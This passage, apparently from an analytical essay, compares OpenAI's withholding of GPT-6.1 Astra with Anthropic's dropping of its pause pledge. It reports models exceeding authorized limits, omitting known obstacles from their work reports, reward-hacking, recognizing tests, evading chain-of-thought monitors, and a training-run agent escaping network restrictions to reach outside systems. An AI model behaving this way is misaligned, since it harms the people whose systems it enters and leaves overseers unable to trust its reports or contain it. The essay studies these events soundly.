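OpenAI had other products to sell in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. It also began selling the 6.1 generation without an Astra model, the strongest class. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Sol is the class just below Astra in price and capability. A cheaper class, Terra, followed on 26 October, as The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports.

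OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade than they would have with an October launch. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5% while it was on sale, a 47-day delay cost the company about 0.6% of a year's revenue. The 5% is a hypothetical figure, and the loss would be greater if customers left during the delay and did not return. Still, a company with a recent flagship already on the market can afford a delay this short.

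The eventual upgrade was also better value than the model it replaced. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that the upgrade scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Developers pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra.

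It is harder to tell whether a competitor gained from the shelving. Anthropic had trailed OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but its Claude Fable 5.2 was about level with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic was improving its own models throughout, so it could have caught up anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI's new version came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year but was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the cancellation had evidently not driven investors away.

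### What OpenAI accepted in the next version

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on his blog thezvi. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

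That sounds like a version of the second fault for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does not prove that the company lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have misreported its work far more often, or made false claims where its successor only left things out. The first fault, exceeding authorized limits, may also have mattered more in September. But a company that wanted to ship could reach the same result by deciding that a smaller regression was acceptable.

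GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and infers that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. If he is right, holding new models to the same pass mark would not keep them equally safe, because a model could pass by behaving well only when it suspected a test.

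An outside test by the company Gray Swan, which measured how often models resorted to reward hacking, gives a better impression of the new model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking is a different fault from exceeding one's authority, and some of these rates could be lower because the models recognized the test. Even so, the rates differ almost eightyfold between companies that sell to many of the same customers, which is hard to explain if competition determines how much misconduct a developer must tolerate.

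### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for developing models with dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead based the policy on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and on Risk Reports about its models.

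Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one developer would not stop the others. Dangerous capabilities would arrive anyway, less careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would have less influence over the outcome. Critch similarly argues that if one participant refuses a role, another takes it over.

The argument is strongest for harms that any developer could cause. If three companies are about to sell models that can help someone build a weapon, withholding one still leaves buyers with two others. The argument is much weaker for harms caused by a developer's own agents. A company that withholds an agent likely to break into strangers' computers prevents those particular break-ins, whatever its competitors release. Most of GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were of this second kind.

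Critics of the change can object that a promise to pause only when ahead will rarely apply. If three developers each promise to pause only when they are at least six months ahead, and the leader is two months ahead, none of them has to stop, even if all three think the danger is unacceptable. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models were about level in November, so neither company could easily have claimed a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is large enough. The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*.

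If a company expects to break a promise under pressure, keeping it on paper misleads people, and a narrower commitment may be more honest. But staff can cite an unconditional promise when they argue with management, and competitors have reason to think the company will match their restraint. Anthropic gave up those benefits before anyone could see whether its old promise would hold in a close race.

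### A short delay and an open-ended pause

OpenAI's decision carried less competitive risk than the pause Anthropic had promised. OpenAI held back a release but continued to refine the underlying model while it investigated the regression. Anthropic's old pledge would have paused development itself until adequate safeguards existed. A company with a two-month lead over a steadily improving competitor can delay a launch by 47 days and still be first, but a one-year pause in development would leave it ten months behind.

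OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got through a gap in the network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

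Before restarting its paused training, OpenAI used AI agents to look for escape routes, and they found vulnerabilities it had not known about. It fixed these and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. The pause could be short because OpenAI found precautions that let training continue. Faults in a model's learned tendencies may take much longer to correct, and nobody can promise how long.

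OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Businesses considering whether to give an agent access to their files, and their lawyers, would have noticed if OpenAI had released another model that ignored instructions.

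Eleven days before the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, OpenAI was already on record as saying that the industry had not solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Launching a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests would have made that statement look insincere. Some of the pressure to hold the model back therefore came from the same customers and investors who wanted a stronger one. Anthropic rewrote its policy months before these incidents, when caution had fewer obvious commercial benefits.

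Each company could have reversed its own decision. The press reports mention no regulator or court that told OpenAI to withhold the model, and OpenAI's management could have approved the launch over the safety team's objections. Anthropic had written its own pledge and could rewrite it without its customers' consent, though public criticism was the main drawback.

### How far the two decisions generalize

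A single cancelled launch does not show that restraint lasts. OpenAI had just suffered several embarrassing incidents, had a new flagship on sale, and replaced the cancelled model within two months. The April 2025 rollback was also quick, but OpenAI was relying on user signals again before the end of the year. A harder test would be a profitable model whose faults mainly hurt people who aren't customers, when a competitor already sells something equivalent and no fix is expected soon. Outsiders also hear about only some decisions, so a company that quietly approves nine doubtful versions and publicly rejects the tenth will look more cautious than it is.

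Anthropic's change is similarly weak evidence that developers cannot hold back, because a company can show restraint that no policy requires. A few months after removing the commitment, Anthropic accepted weaker business skills in Claude Opus 4.8 to make the model more honest, although later Claude models lied to suppliers again. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic releasing a model that the old rules would have stopped.

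For OpenAI, the most useful evidence would be GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests of scope and honest reporting, compared with those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on both than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay led to a real improvement. If their scores were close, the standard probably changed between September and November. Publishing a pass mark before the next model is ready would let outsiders notice such a change when it happens.
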